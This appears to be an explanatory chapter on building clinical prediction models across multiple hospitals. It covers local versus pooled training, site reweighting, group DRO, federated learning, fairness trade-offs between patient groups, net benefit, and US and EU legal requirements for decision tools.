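General facts about a hospital can partly replace hospital-specific terms in a model. Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the limits of localization*, combined models of kidney injury after heart surgery from 23 American hospitals. Adding each hospital's injury rates and university affiliation raised the AUC for any injury from 0.826 to 0.832 in later patients. At four new hospitals, they used only university affiliation, and the AUC did not improve.

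Site terms don't always improve discrimination. In the antibiotic study, adding the patient's centre as a predictor changed the median AUC by less than 0.001, and the released models leave it out. But an AUC calculated within each centre doesn't change when the model's baseline risk for that centre is corrected, so the predicted risks may still have improved.

### One model per site, or one for all

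Barak-Corren and colleagues compared four ways to predict which emergency patients will be admitted: a pooled model, models applied unchanged at other hospitals, a local model trained at each hospital, and a hybrid. In the hybrid, a hospital took the 20 most useful predictors found at another hospital and fitted new coefficients to its own patients. They call this the "calibrated" model, but it is a local refit, not a correction of predicted risks.

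| AUC at | Local model | Pooled model | Borrowed predictors, local coefficients | Another hospital's model, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 and 0.88 | 0.62 and 0.64 |
| Los Angeles | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.85 and 0.62 |
| Massachusetts general hospital | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 and 0.91 | 0.74 and 0.65 |

Borrowing coefficients reduced performance a lot, while borrowing only the list of predictors reduced it slightly. The local and pooled models performed equally well, but every hospital had at least 76,000 visits, so none needed the others' data.

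Results are less clear with fewer patients. Savalli, Wichmann and colleagues (2024), in *Multicenter comparative analysis of local and aggregated data training strategies*, studied 6,046 covid-19 patients at 14 Brazilian hospitals with 47 to 1,500 patients each. They compared local training with seven ways of using other hospitals' data. Local training gave the highest AUC at 11 hospitals for predicting admission to intensive care and at 10 for mechanical ventilation. It was never best at three of the smallest hospitals, which had 47, 73 and 91 patients.

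The evidence for some of those wins is weak. The researchers chose the best strategy and the best of three algorithms on the same patients they used to report the AUC. One hospital where local training won had only 56 patients, about 17 of them in the test set. The pooled models also had no indicator for the hospital, although the share of patients admitted to intensive care ranged from 22% in Brazil's Northeast to 95% in the Midwest. A pooled model with such an indicator might have done better.

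Cao and colleagues found the opposite in 43,926 operations at 23 hospitals. No hospital did best with a local model, for any severity of kidney injury. Small hospitals gained most from the others' data, and five had too few cases to fit a local model for any kidney injury. The pooled model reached an AUC above 0.80 at four of those five. Pooling data from only four hospitals gave about half of the total gain.

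The type of outcome may explain the disagreement. The strongest predictor of kidney injury was the first blood creatinine level after surgery, which means much the same in every hospital. But admission to intensive care is a staff decision that depends on beds and local habits, so data from other hospitals may be misleading. Cao and colleagues did not check calibration at each hospital, so their pooled model might still need a local baseline.

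### Weight towards a known destination

If a team knows where the model will be used, it can weight the training patients to resemble that population. When that population is a known mix of the training sites, each patient's weight is their site's share of future patients divided by its share of the training data. Suppose campus B supplied 25% of the training data but will soon see 60% of all patients. Its patients get a weight of 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4, and campus A's get 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53. The effective sample size falls from 800 to 484.

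For a hospital outside the training data, the weights are calculated by comparing its patients' findings with those of the training patients, as in the Boston readmission study. This requires records of the new hospital's patients but not their outcomes, which is useful before a model has been in use there. Weighting did not help in Boston, where patients with the same findings had different risks at different hospitals. It also cannot make up for a kind of patient missing from every training site.

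### Train for the worst-off site

Fixed weights don't guarantee a good result at any particular site. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead looks for the coefficients that make the largest of the sites' average penalties as small as possible:

minimise the maximum of (average penalty at site 1, …, average penalty at site S)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give a training method that adjusts the site weights as it goes. Each site starts with a weight q_s, and the weights add up to 1. The program then repeats three steps:

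1. Multiply each q_s by e^(η × penalty at site s), where η sets how fast the weights change.
2. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Move the coefficients a small step in the direction that lowers the penalties, with each site's pull in proportion to q_s.

In the one-sign example, the unweighted fit has average penalties of 0.515 at campus A and 0.806 at campus B. If both weights start at 0.5 and η is 1, campus B's weight rises to 0.57 in the first round.

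This example also shows the method's main danger. The lowest penalty campus B can reach is 0.693, when every patient gets a risk of 50%. Campus B has the higher penalty up to that point, so training continues until the model predicts 50% for everyone at both campuses. The AUC at campus A falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and campus B's stays at 0.50. A version that compared each site's penalty with the lowest possible there would avoid this. It would settle at risks of about 65% and 35%, almost the same as with equal-site weights.

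Sagawa and colleagues had better results with neural networks for images and text, where ordinary training had learned shortcuts, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them. The table gives accuracy in the worst-off group of examples:

| Task | Ordinary training | Equal weight per group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | 64% | 88% | 91% |
| Blond or dark hair | 48% | 83% | 89% |
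| Whether two sentences agree | 66% | 65% | 78% |

Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The gains depended on strong regularisation or early stopping, for the same reason that sample weights lose their effect in very flexible models. For logistic regression, Sagawa and colleagues' theory implies that some fixed set of site weights would give the same solution as group DRO, so what group DRO contributes is a way to find those weights.

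Group DRO has performed much less well on clinical data. In the antibiotic study, it had a median AUC of 0.711 at one centre, compared with 0.720 for plain pooling. Pfohl and colleagues tried five versions, including one that adjusts for how common the outcome is in each group, but these seldom beat ordinary training. When they grouped patients by age, group DRO lowered the AUC and worsened calibration, particularly for younger patients. Training can stop a model from relying on a shortcut such as a bird's background, but it can't make a group's outcomes easier to predict from the available findings.

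### Combine models without sharing records

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their records. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own patients and sends only the model's coefficients to a central server. The server averages them and returns the result for the next round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who developed the method for mobile phones, weight each participant by its share of the data:

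new coefficient = Σ (n_s / N) × coefficient from site s

Weighting each hospital by its share of the records, n_s / N, recreates the site imbalance. If every hospital takes a single fitting step per round, the average is exactly the step that pooled data would give. Replacing n_s / N with 1 / S weights the sites equally, still without sharing records. In the one-sign example, the local coefficients are 2.77 and 0. One round of averaging gives 2.08 with size weights and 1.39 with equal weights, close to the 1.94 and 1.24 from fitting the pooled records.

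*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness* (2026) studied heart patients at four hospitals. Weighting the hospitals by size instead of equally raised average performance from 70.9% to 74.3% but lowered performance at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 63.0%.

Equal weights can also do badly, because a small hospital's coefficients may be mostly noise. For the most severe kidney injuries, Cao and colleagues' simple average had an AUC of 0.838, compared with 0.884 for weighting by size and 0.911 for pooling the records. *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms* reports that, across eleven Austrian hospital networks, the AUC for predicting delirium was 0.794 with equal weights, about 0.84 with weights based on each network's data, and 0.855 for the pooled model.

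Weighting models by performance can still favour large hospitals. Park, Sung and colleagues (2021), in *Weight-Based Framework for Predictive Modeling of Multiple Databases With Noniterative Communication*, combined models from ten intensive care hospitals in a single exchange. The combined model's AUC was 0.82, similar to the pooled model's 0.81. Models with a lower total penalty across all the hospitals' patients got more weight. Because that total counts every patient equally, it favours models that suit the largest hospitals.

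Personalised methods let each site keep its own version of the model and pull it towards a shared one, much as random effects do. Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction*, tried one at an Amsterdam hospital and the English blood service. Averaging the sites' models, weighted by size, gave a lower AUC at both sites than local training. The personalised method raised the AUC from 0.947 to 0.959 in Amsterdam and from 0.856 to 0.867 at the blood service. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower AUC from averaging to the weighting by size, but Amsterdam had only 1.4 times as many training samples, so equal weights would have been similar. The difference between the two patient groups is a more likely cause.

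The same method helped nearly all the sites when they were more alike. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) tested it at 25 centres of a blood donor trial. The AUC improved at 24, and centres with the weakest local models tended to gain most.

How much a hospital gains from federated learning also depends on the type of model. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) reported that, across 21 Brazilian hospitals, AUC was higher than with local training by an average of 0.002 for logistic regression and 0.06 for a small neural network. The substantial gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

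### When sites measure different things

None of these methods can correct a finding or outcome that means different things at different sites. Zhang and colleagues defined iron deficiency at both sites as blood ferritin below 15 micrograms per litre. Inflammation raises ferritin, and many of the Amsterdam patients were ill, so some who lacked iron probably counted as healthy. Among people above the cut-off, the median ferritin was 602 in Amsterdam and 39 among the blood donors. Raising the cut-off to 30, as doctors often do to allow for inflammation, helps more than any weighting could.

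Agreeing on definitions takes work and loses information. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues kept only the 610 of 677 candidate columns that were available at all four centres. One centre had no data on vital signs, so no released model uses them. The team also had to check the timing of antibiotics. In Stanford's raw records, 54% of patients appeared to have already received one when staff took the culture. Many of the antibiotic entries were from the same day and might have come after the culture, so the team excluded them.

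### Which remedy fits which fault

| Fault | How it shows at the site | What to try first | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong baseline risk | Good AUC, calibration slope near 1, intercept far from 0 | Correct for local prevalence, or add a site intercept | Ranking |
| Risks too extreme or too cautious | Good AUC, slope far from 1 | Platt scaling, if the site has thousands of patients | Ranking |
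| Unsuitable threshold | Good calibration, but too many missed cases or false alarms | A local threshold | The trade-off between missed cases and false alarms |
| Poor ranking, and a local refit does better | AUC well below the refitted AUC, with a few hundred cases | Site-by-predictor terms or a local model; for a short rule, equal-site weights when choosing the questions | Performance at new sites |
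| Poor ranking, and a local refit does no better | AUC close to the refitted AUC, both low | Better predictors | Patients too alike for any model to rank well |
| Too few patients | Very wide confidence intervals | A pooled model with random effects and a local baseline, while collecting more data | Findings that carry a different risk at that site |
| Different measurement | Findings or outcomes far more common at one site, with no medical reason | Shared definitions and a check of the records; otherwise drop the predictor and refit | Whatever the dropped predictor contributed |

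## Who gains and who loses when patients are reweighted

Sample weights add no information, so weighting that improves a model for one group of patients often makes it worse for another. Whether this trade-off is fair depends on what the team wants from the model.

### Three aims and three models

In an invented example, a large campus treats 300 patients a year with a certain condition, and a small campus treats 100. A team must choose between three models:

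| | Missed at the large campus | Missed at the small campus | Missed in total | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 24 (8%) | 24 (24%) | 48 | 16% |
| Model 2 | 36 (12%) | 16 (16%) | 52 | 14% |
| Model 3 | 45 (15%) | 15 (15%) | 60 | 15% |

If every patient counts equally, Model 1 is best because it misses the fewest cases, and a missed case does the same harm at either campus. Someone who didn't know which campus they would go to, but knew that three in four patients go to the large one, would also choose Model 1. But patients near the small campus know where they will go, and Model 1 misses them three times as often.

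If every site counts equally, Model 2 is best. The large campus has three times as many patients as the small one, so under equal site weights, preventing one missed case at the small campus justifies up to three extra missed cases at the large one. Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 adds 12 missed cases at the large campus and prevents 8 at the small one, or 1.5 added for each one prevented, which is within that limit. Moving from Model 2 to Model 3 exceeds it, adding 9 and preventing only 1.

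The best argument for this exchange rate is that each campus has to decide whether to adopt the model, and doctors have little reason to use one that misses a quarter of their cases. But the rate depends on what counts as a site. If the large campus registered its emergency department and its referral unit as two sites of equal size, its share of the total weight would rise from a half to two thirds. A patient at the small campus would then count as 1.5 patients at the large one, although nobody's care or records had changed.

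Model 3 is best if the priority is the worst-served group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, connect this aim to the maximin principle in political philosophy, which counts only benefits to the worst off. The argument for it is that the people who get the worst service have the strongest claim to an improvement. But this principle sets no limit on the harm to everyone else. Under maximin, nine extra missed cases are acceptable to prevent one, and 90 would be too, as long as the large campus did not become the worse-served one. Prioritarianism, a milder view, gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off but still counts everyone else's losses.

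### Small sites are not always disadvantaged

Small sites do not always serve the neglected patients a team may want to help by choosing equal-site weights. They could in the Tennessee network, which has one large city hospital and two small, mostly rural ones. But in the brain-injury study, the large site, Oakland, was the safety-net campus, and equal weighting cut its share of the total weight from 75% to 50%.

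Feng and colleagues used the weights to make the rule work at both campuses, not to correct a disadvantage. The same weights would be a poor way to help low-income families. Suppose 60% of the children at Oakland and 20% of those at Mission Bay came from such families. Weighting would then reduce low-income children's share of the data from 50% to 40%.

A team that wants to help a disadvantaged group should therefore identify its members directly and measure how well the model performs for them. The main text of the brain-injury study gives results by campus, but not by ethnicity, income or age. Feng and colleagues suggest that future versions could search for the patients for whom the model performs worst and pass the result to the AI agent.

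### Losing inside a site that gains

Equal-site weights treat all patients at a site alike, so the site's largest group still has the most influence on the model. Suppose the small site has 40 patients with the condition, 30 from one ethnic group and 10 from another:

| Patients missed | Without weights | With equal-site weights |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 12 of 30 (40%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Smaller group | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
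| Whole site | 14 of 40 (35%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

Performance improves for the site as a whole but worsens for its smaller group. With only ten cases, an increase from two missed patients to four could easily be due to chance, so a real loss of this kind could also go unnoticed.

Reweighting the brain-injury rule may have affected babies and older children differently. The weighted search dropped a question about swelling at the back of the head, which a doctor can check in a baby, and added questions about headache and normal gait, which are of little use for a baby who can't talk or walk. But the unweighted rule also had two questions, about vision and memory, that are hard to answer for a baby. Only separate results for the youngest children could show whether they gained or lost.

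*One Size Fits None* (2025), a study of three clinical prediction tasks, found that differences between patient groups often did not show in the overall figures. A racial gap can also run in opposite directions at different hospitals, as in the intensive care models described earlier, so giving one hospital more weight could narrow or widen the gap.

### A simulation of who pays

Ionescu and colleagues measured how group-by-outcome weights move errors between groups. They did not study equal-site weights. They used simulated patients because real records may contain errors that reflect unequal care, which makes it hard to tell whether weights correct a bias or create one.

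Each simulated data set had 10,000 people in two groups. Each person's risk depended on three characteristics and group membership. Group A made up 20% or 50% of the people, and its prevalence was 7%, 10% or 13.5%, compared with 10% in group B. The researchers simulated each of these six combinations 3,000 times. Each time, they trained six types of classifier on 70% of the people, with and without weights, and tested them on the rest. They counted a predicted risk of at least 50% as a positive result.

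Weighting did the clearest harm when group A was a minority with the higher prevalence. Without weights, a logistic regression missed 30.7% of cases in group A and about 41% in group B. With weights, it missed 36.8% and about 39%. The gap shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but 74% of the reduction came from group A's miss rate rising, which meant about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of group A.

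In a population of 10,000, group A would have 2,000 members and 270 cases, and the weights would cause about 16 more of those cases to be missed. Group B would have 800 cases, and about 17 fewer would be missed. The weights would therefore mostly shift missed cases from the larger group to the smaller one and barely change the total. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier and combination, so a team that looked only at accuracy would not notice this shift.

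The cost to the group with the higher prevalence depended on its size:

| Group with the higher prevalence | Its prevalence | Prevalence in the other group | Shift in its log odds | Rise in its false negative rate | More missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of people | 13.5% | 10% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% of people | 13.5% | 10% | −0.16 | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% of people | 10% | 7% | −0.18 | 5.3 points | 53 |
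| 80% of people | 10% | 7% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 |

The last row shows the situation where these weights help a minority. When group A had the lower prevalence, its false negative rate fell by 11.2 points while the majority's rose by 2.0. Only 15% of the narrowing in the gap came from the majority's increase. The total number of missed cases again changed little, though, with about 16 fewer in the minority and 16 more in the majority.

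The pattern held for all six classifiers. When the minority had the higher prevalence, weighting raised its false negative rate. The smallest increase was 3.9 points, with gradient boosting (a sequence of small decision trees), and the largest was 6.2 points, with a penalised logistic regression. With a single decision tree, the two groups had almost equal rates before weighting, and weighting made the minority's rate 4.3 points higher than the majority's.

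### Why the smaller group moves further

As in the earlier two-campus example, the smaller group's risks shift further because the overall prevalence is closer to the larger group's. In the first row of the table, the shift of −0.26 turns a true risk of 56% into a predicted risk of 50%. Weighting therefore moves people in group A with true risks between 50% and 56% from above the threshold to below it. In group B, a small upward shift moves people with true risks between 48% and 50% above the threshold.

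The size of the harm therefore depends on how many cases have risks close to the threshold. A threshold of 50% is high for medicine. By a rough calculation for the same simulated population, the minority's false negative rate would rise by only about 1 percentage point at a threshold of 10%, because few of its cases have risks near 10%.

Ionescu and colleagues also describe an exception, using postpartum depression as the example. Women from ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened, so their records may miss some cases. Suppose the true prevalence is 12% in every group, but the records show only 6% in a minority that makes up a fifth of the women. The overall recorded prevalence is then 10.8%, and the weights adjust each group's predicted risks as if this were its own prevalence. This raises the minority's average predicted risk from about 6% to about 11%, much closer to the true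 12%, and lowers the majority's slightly, from about 12% to about 11%.

The same weights can therefore correct an error or cause one, and a team can't tell which from the training data alone. It needs outside evidence, such as a sample of patients who all had the same test. The simulation also assumed accurate records and let the models use group membership as a predictor. Developers of clinical models often leave out race. Other predictors may then partly stand in for it, and the weights may have different effects.

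### Calibration and equal error rates conflict

No choice of weights can make a model fair by every common definition. In the invented data, 60% of patients at campus A and 20% at campus B have the condition, and a symptom occurs in 80% of patients with it and 20% of the others. The correct risks with and without the symptom are 86% and 27% at campus A, and 50% and 6% at campus B. A model that predicts these four risks is perfectly calibrated at both campuses, but its error rates depend on the threshold:

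| Threshold | Cases missed, A | False alarms among patients without the condition, A | Cases missed, B | False alarms among patients without the condition, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0% |

The two campuses' error rates match at 30%, but not at 20% or 60%. Even at 30%, a positive result means something different at each campus, because 86% of flagged patients have the condition at campus A, compared with 50% at campus B.

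Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a model can meet three requirements at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same prevalence. The requirements are calibration within each group, the same average predicted risk in every group for patients with the condition, and the same average predicted risk in every group for patients without it. They also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have almost the same prevalence.

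A short calculation explains why. Let p be a group's prevalence, x the average predicted risk of its patients with the condition, and y that of its patients without it. If the model is calibrated, the average predicted risk for the whole group equals its prevalence:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

which is the same as

y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is 1.5 at campus A and 0.25 at campus B, so x and y can't both be the same at the two campuses unless prediction is perfect (x is 1 and y is 0). In the example, patients with the condition have an average predicted risk of 74% at campus A and 41% at campus B, although every predicted risk is correct. A calibrated model also can't have equal error rates at every threshold unless it predicts perfectly, because equal error rates would give both campuses the same x and y.

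Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a related formula for a single threshold:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Suppose the PPV is 75% and the false negative rate is 10% at both campuses. Campus A then has 324 correctly flagged patients and 108 false alarms, and campus B has 36 and 12. The false positive rate is 45% at campus A (108 of 240 patients without the condition) and 7.5% at campus B (12 of 160). To lower campus A's rate to 7.5% with the same PPV, the model would have to miss 85% of the cases there.

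Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones as high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones as low risk. Critics cited these error rates as evidence of bias. Defenders replied, accurately, that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

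Error rates can also be equal for whole groups but differ within them. Chouldechova found that the gap in false positives persisted among defendants with only minor charges and few earlier offences. She argues that someone has to decide how finely to divide the groups. A team that equalises error rates between hospitals has to make the same decision about the patients in each hospital.

In medicine, a positive result often brings something useful, such as a scan, so a high false negative rate is usually the more serious problem. Calibration is still important, because it lets a doctor treat a 10% risk the same way in every patient. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. When a rule guides a decision at one threshold, it is sensible to calibrate the risks at each site first, and then ask whether better tests or better data are needed to reduce the remaining difference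 in missed cases.

### Making one group worse off for the sake of equality

A team can close a performance gap between two patient groups by improving results for the worse-served group, worsening them for the better-served group, or both. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise cases where the better-served group loses without helping the other, which philosophers call levelling down.

The main example is an imagined system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in white patients. The team first changes the least certain low-risk labels among Black patients to high risk. This finds more cancers but causes more unnecessary checks. Eventually, further changes would cause too many errors while some of the gap remains. The team could close the rest of the gap by changing some white patients from high risk to low risk, but more white patients would then have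 undiagnosed cancer, and no Black patient would be better off.

Few teams would deliberately worsen one group's results to make two groups equal, but their software can do it. A program that must equalise two groups' rates while keeping accuracy high makes the changes that reduce accuracy least. These are usually changes to uncertain predictions, and both groups have some, so the program raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In one example, which used group-by-outcome weights on credit data, women's results improved and men's got worse.

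They point out that such results don't prove that the loss was avoidable. Researchers often report only the size of the gap between groups, which hides who lost and whether anyone gained. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), several models that interpret chest X-rays had small gaps but performed much worse overall than the best models. Reporting each group's results avoids this problem.

Equal-site weights can level down even though they aren't designed to equalise results, and so can methods that focus on the worst-off site. In the earlier one-sign example, minimising the largest site penalty ruined the ranking at campus A to improve calibration at campus B. A local correction could have improved calibration at campus B just as much without harming campus A. It is useful to compare every site's results with and without weights and check whether each loss was necessary for a gain elsewhere.

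### When a loss might be justified, and what to do instead

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be right. It can remove an unfair advantage in a competition for scarce goods, such as the high funding of men's college sports, which most colleges could not afford to extend to everyone. It can also serve as a temporary protest, as when a county in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. They see little room for such arguments in cancer screening, because a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing away from another.

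That last point is weaker when capacity is limited. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses caused by the fairness method from losses that limited resources make unavoidable. If an emergency department can do only 50 scans a day, and a new rule gives scans to five more children from one group, five other children will not get one. Fairness then depends on which children benefit most from the scans.

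Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. For example, the model might have to find at least 90% of the cases in each group. They lower the threshold for any group that falls short and leave the others unchanged. They demonstrated the method on American income data, setting a minimum share of positive decisions. As they raised the minimum, accuracy fell. The disadvantaged group's share rose until it matched the other group's, and then both shares rose together. They reported results only for the data used to set the thresholds, so the demonstration does not show how well the minimum would hold for new people.

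*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that a team can still aim for equality if it also sets a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that supporters of maximin have not explained why it should apply to groups. That objection matters for hospitals because a model may serve many patients well at the worst-served site and some patients badly at the best-served site.

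Another approach is to improve fairness without leaving any group worse off. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) describes two such methods. One trains a separate model for each group, so that each group does at least as well as it would with the pooled model or another group's model. The other lets the model refer some patients to a human decision-maker. Separate models need enough cases in each group, and referrals take doctors' time, so small hospitals may find both methods difficult.

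Strict equality rules can also change how people use a model. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a theoretical model of an idealised doctor who cares about the patient but also earns money from using the AI. In this setting, requiring equal accuracy distorts the doctor's decisions about when to use the AI. This can harm disadvantaged patients, even if the groups differ only in how much it costs to improve the AI's accuracy. The result does not come from hospital data.

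### Count the benefit before changing the weights

Net benefit puts missed cases and false alarms on one scale. It uses the threshold t at which doctors want to act:

net benefit = patients correctly flagged − patients wrongly flagged × t / (1 − t)

Researchers usually divide the result by the number of patients. A threshold of 15% means that doctors accept about 5.7 false alarms (85/15) for each case they find, so each false alarm offsets about 0.18 of a found case.

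In the invented data, the unweighted model predicts risks of 80% and 20%, so at this threshold it flags everyone. The model with equal-site weights predicts 73% and 14%, so it flags only patients with the symptom. A model with the correct baseline for each campus flags everyone at campus A, where even patients without the symptom have a risk of 27%, but only patients with the symptom at campus B. The table gives the net benefit in cases found:

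| Model | Campus A | Campus B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 317.6 | 11.8 | 329.4 |
| Equal-site weights | 279.5 | 26.4 | 305.9 |
| Correct baseline for each campus | 317.6 | 26.4 | 344.0 |

Weighting improves campus B's result by 14.6 and worsens campus A's by 38.1. This is a net loss if every patient counts equally, but a small net gain if each campus B patient counts as three, since 3 × 14.6 is 43.8. The weights are unnecessary here under either count, because correcting the baseline gives each campus its best result in the table.

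Net benefit adds up patients, so large sites have more influence on the total, which can hide results at small sites unless the team also reports each site separately. It also cannot exceed the number of patients with the condition, so it is usually higher at sites where the condition is more common. It is therefore useful for comparing two models at one site, but not for judging which of two sites a model serves better.

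Separate thresholds for each group can also cause too many false alarms. Ionescu and colleagues suggested thresholds that equalise the false negative rate as an alternative to weights, but did not test them. If the predicted risks are correct and the threshold is 15%, the model misses no cases at campus A and 20% of cases at campus B. To equalise the rates by finding every case at campus B, the hospital would have to flag everyone there. It would find 8 more cases but cause 128 more false alarms, or 16 per extra case, which is nearly three times as many as the doctors consider acceptable.

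Treating patients with equal risks differently is easier to defend when the predicted risks are wrong for one group and the team can't correct them, or when a missed case does more harm in that group. A remote hospital might use a lower risk threshold for scans because a child who gets worse at home is hours from a surgeon.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health care that receives federal funding. The regulations that implement it, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), still contained rules on decision tools in the government's online text (eCFR) as of July 2026. The rules define a decision tool as any "automated or non-automated" method that supports clinical decisions, so they cover paper scores as well as software.

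According to the text in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, hospitals and other covered organisations must not discriminate through these tools. Since May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

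CURB-65 uses age, so a hospital relying on it must consider that risk. The final brain-injury rule uses none of the listed characteristics, but the general ban still applies to it. A hospital campus is not a protected characteristic, so a lower AUC at Mission Bay would not by itself break these rules, though it could become relevant if the campuses' patients differed in ethnicity or another protected characteristic. The rules do not mention sample weights or require equal error rates. Race-specific thresholds would use race directly, so a hospital should get legal advice before adopting them.

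KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that the US health department issued a final rule in 2026 ending the use of disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Most unequal error rates in prediction models are of this kind. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the rule may make disparate-impact cases about race harder to pursue, but its effect on the rules for decision tools is unclear.

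Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets standards for the data behind high-risk AI systems, which include many AI-based medical devices. Developers must examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is intended for, and must reflect the particular setting where it will be used. Developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions.

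The standard in Article 10 is closer to target-population weighting than to equal weighting, because the data must fit the intended patients but hospitals need not have equal shares. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them by up to a year, so developers should check which date is in force.
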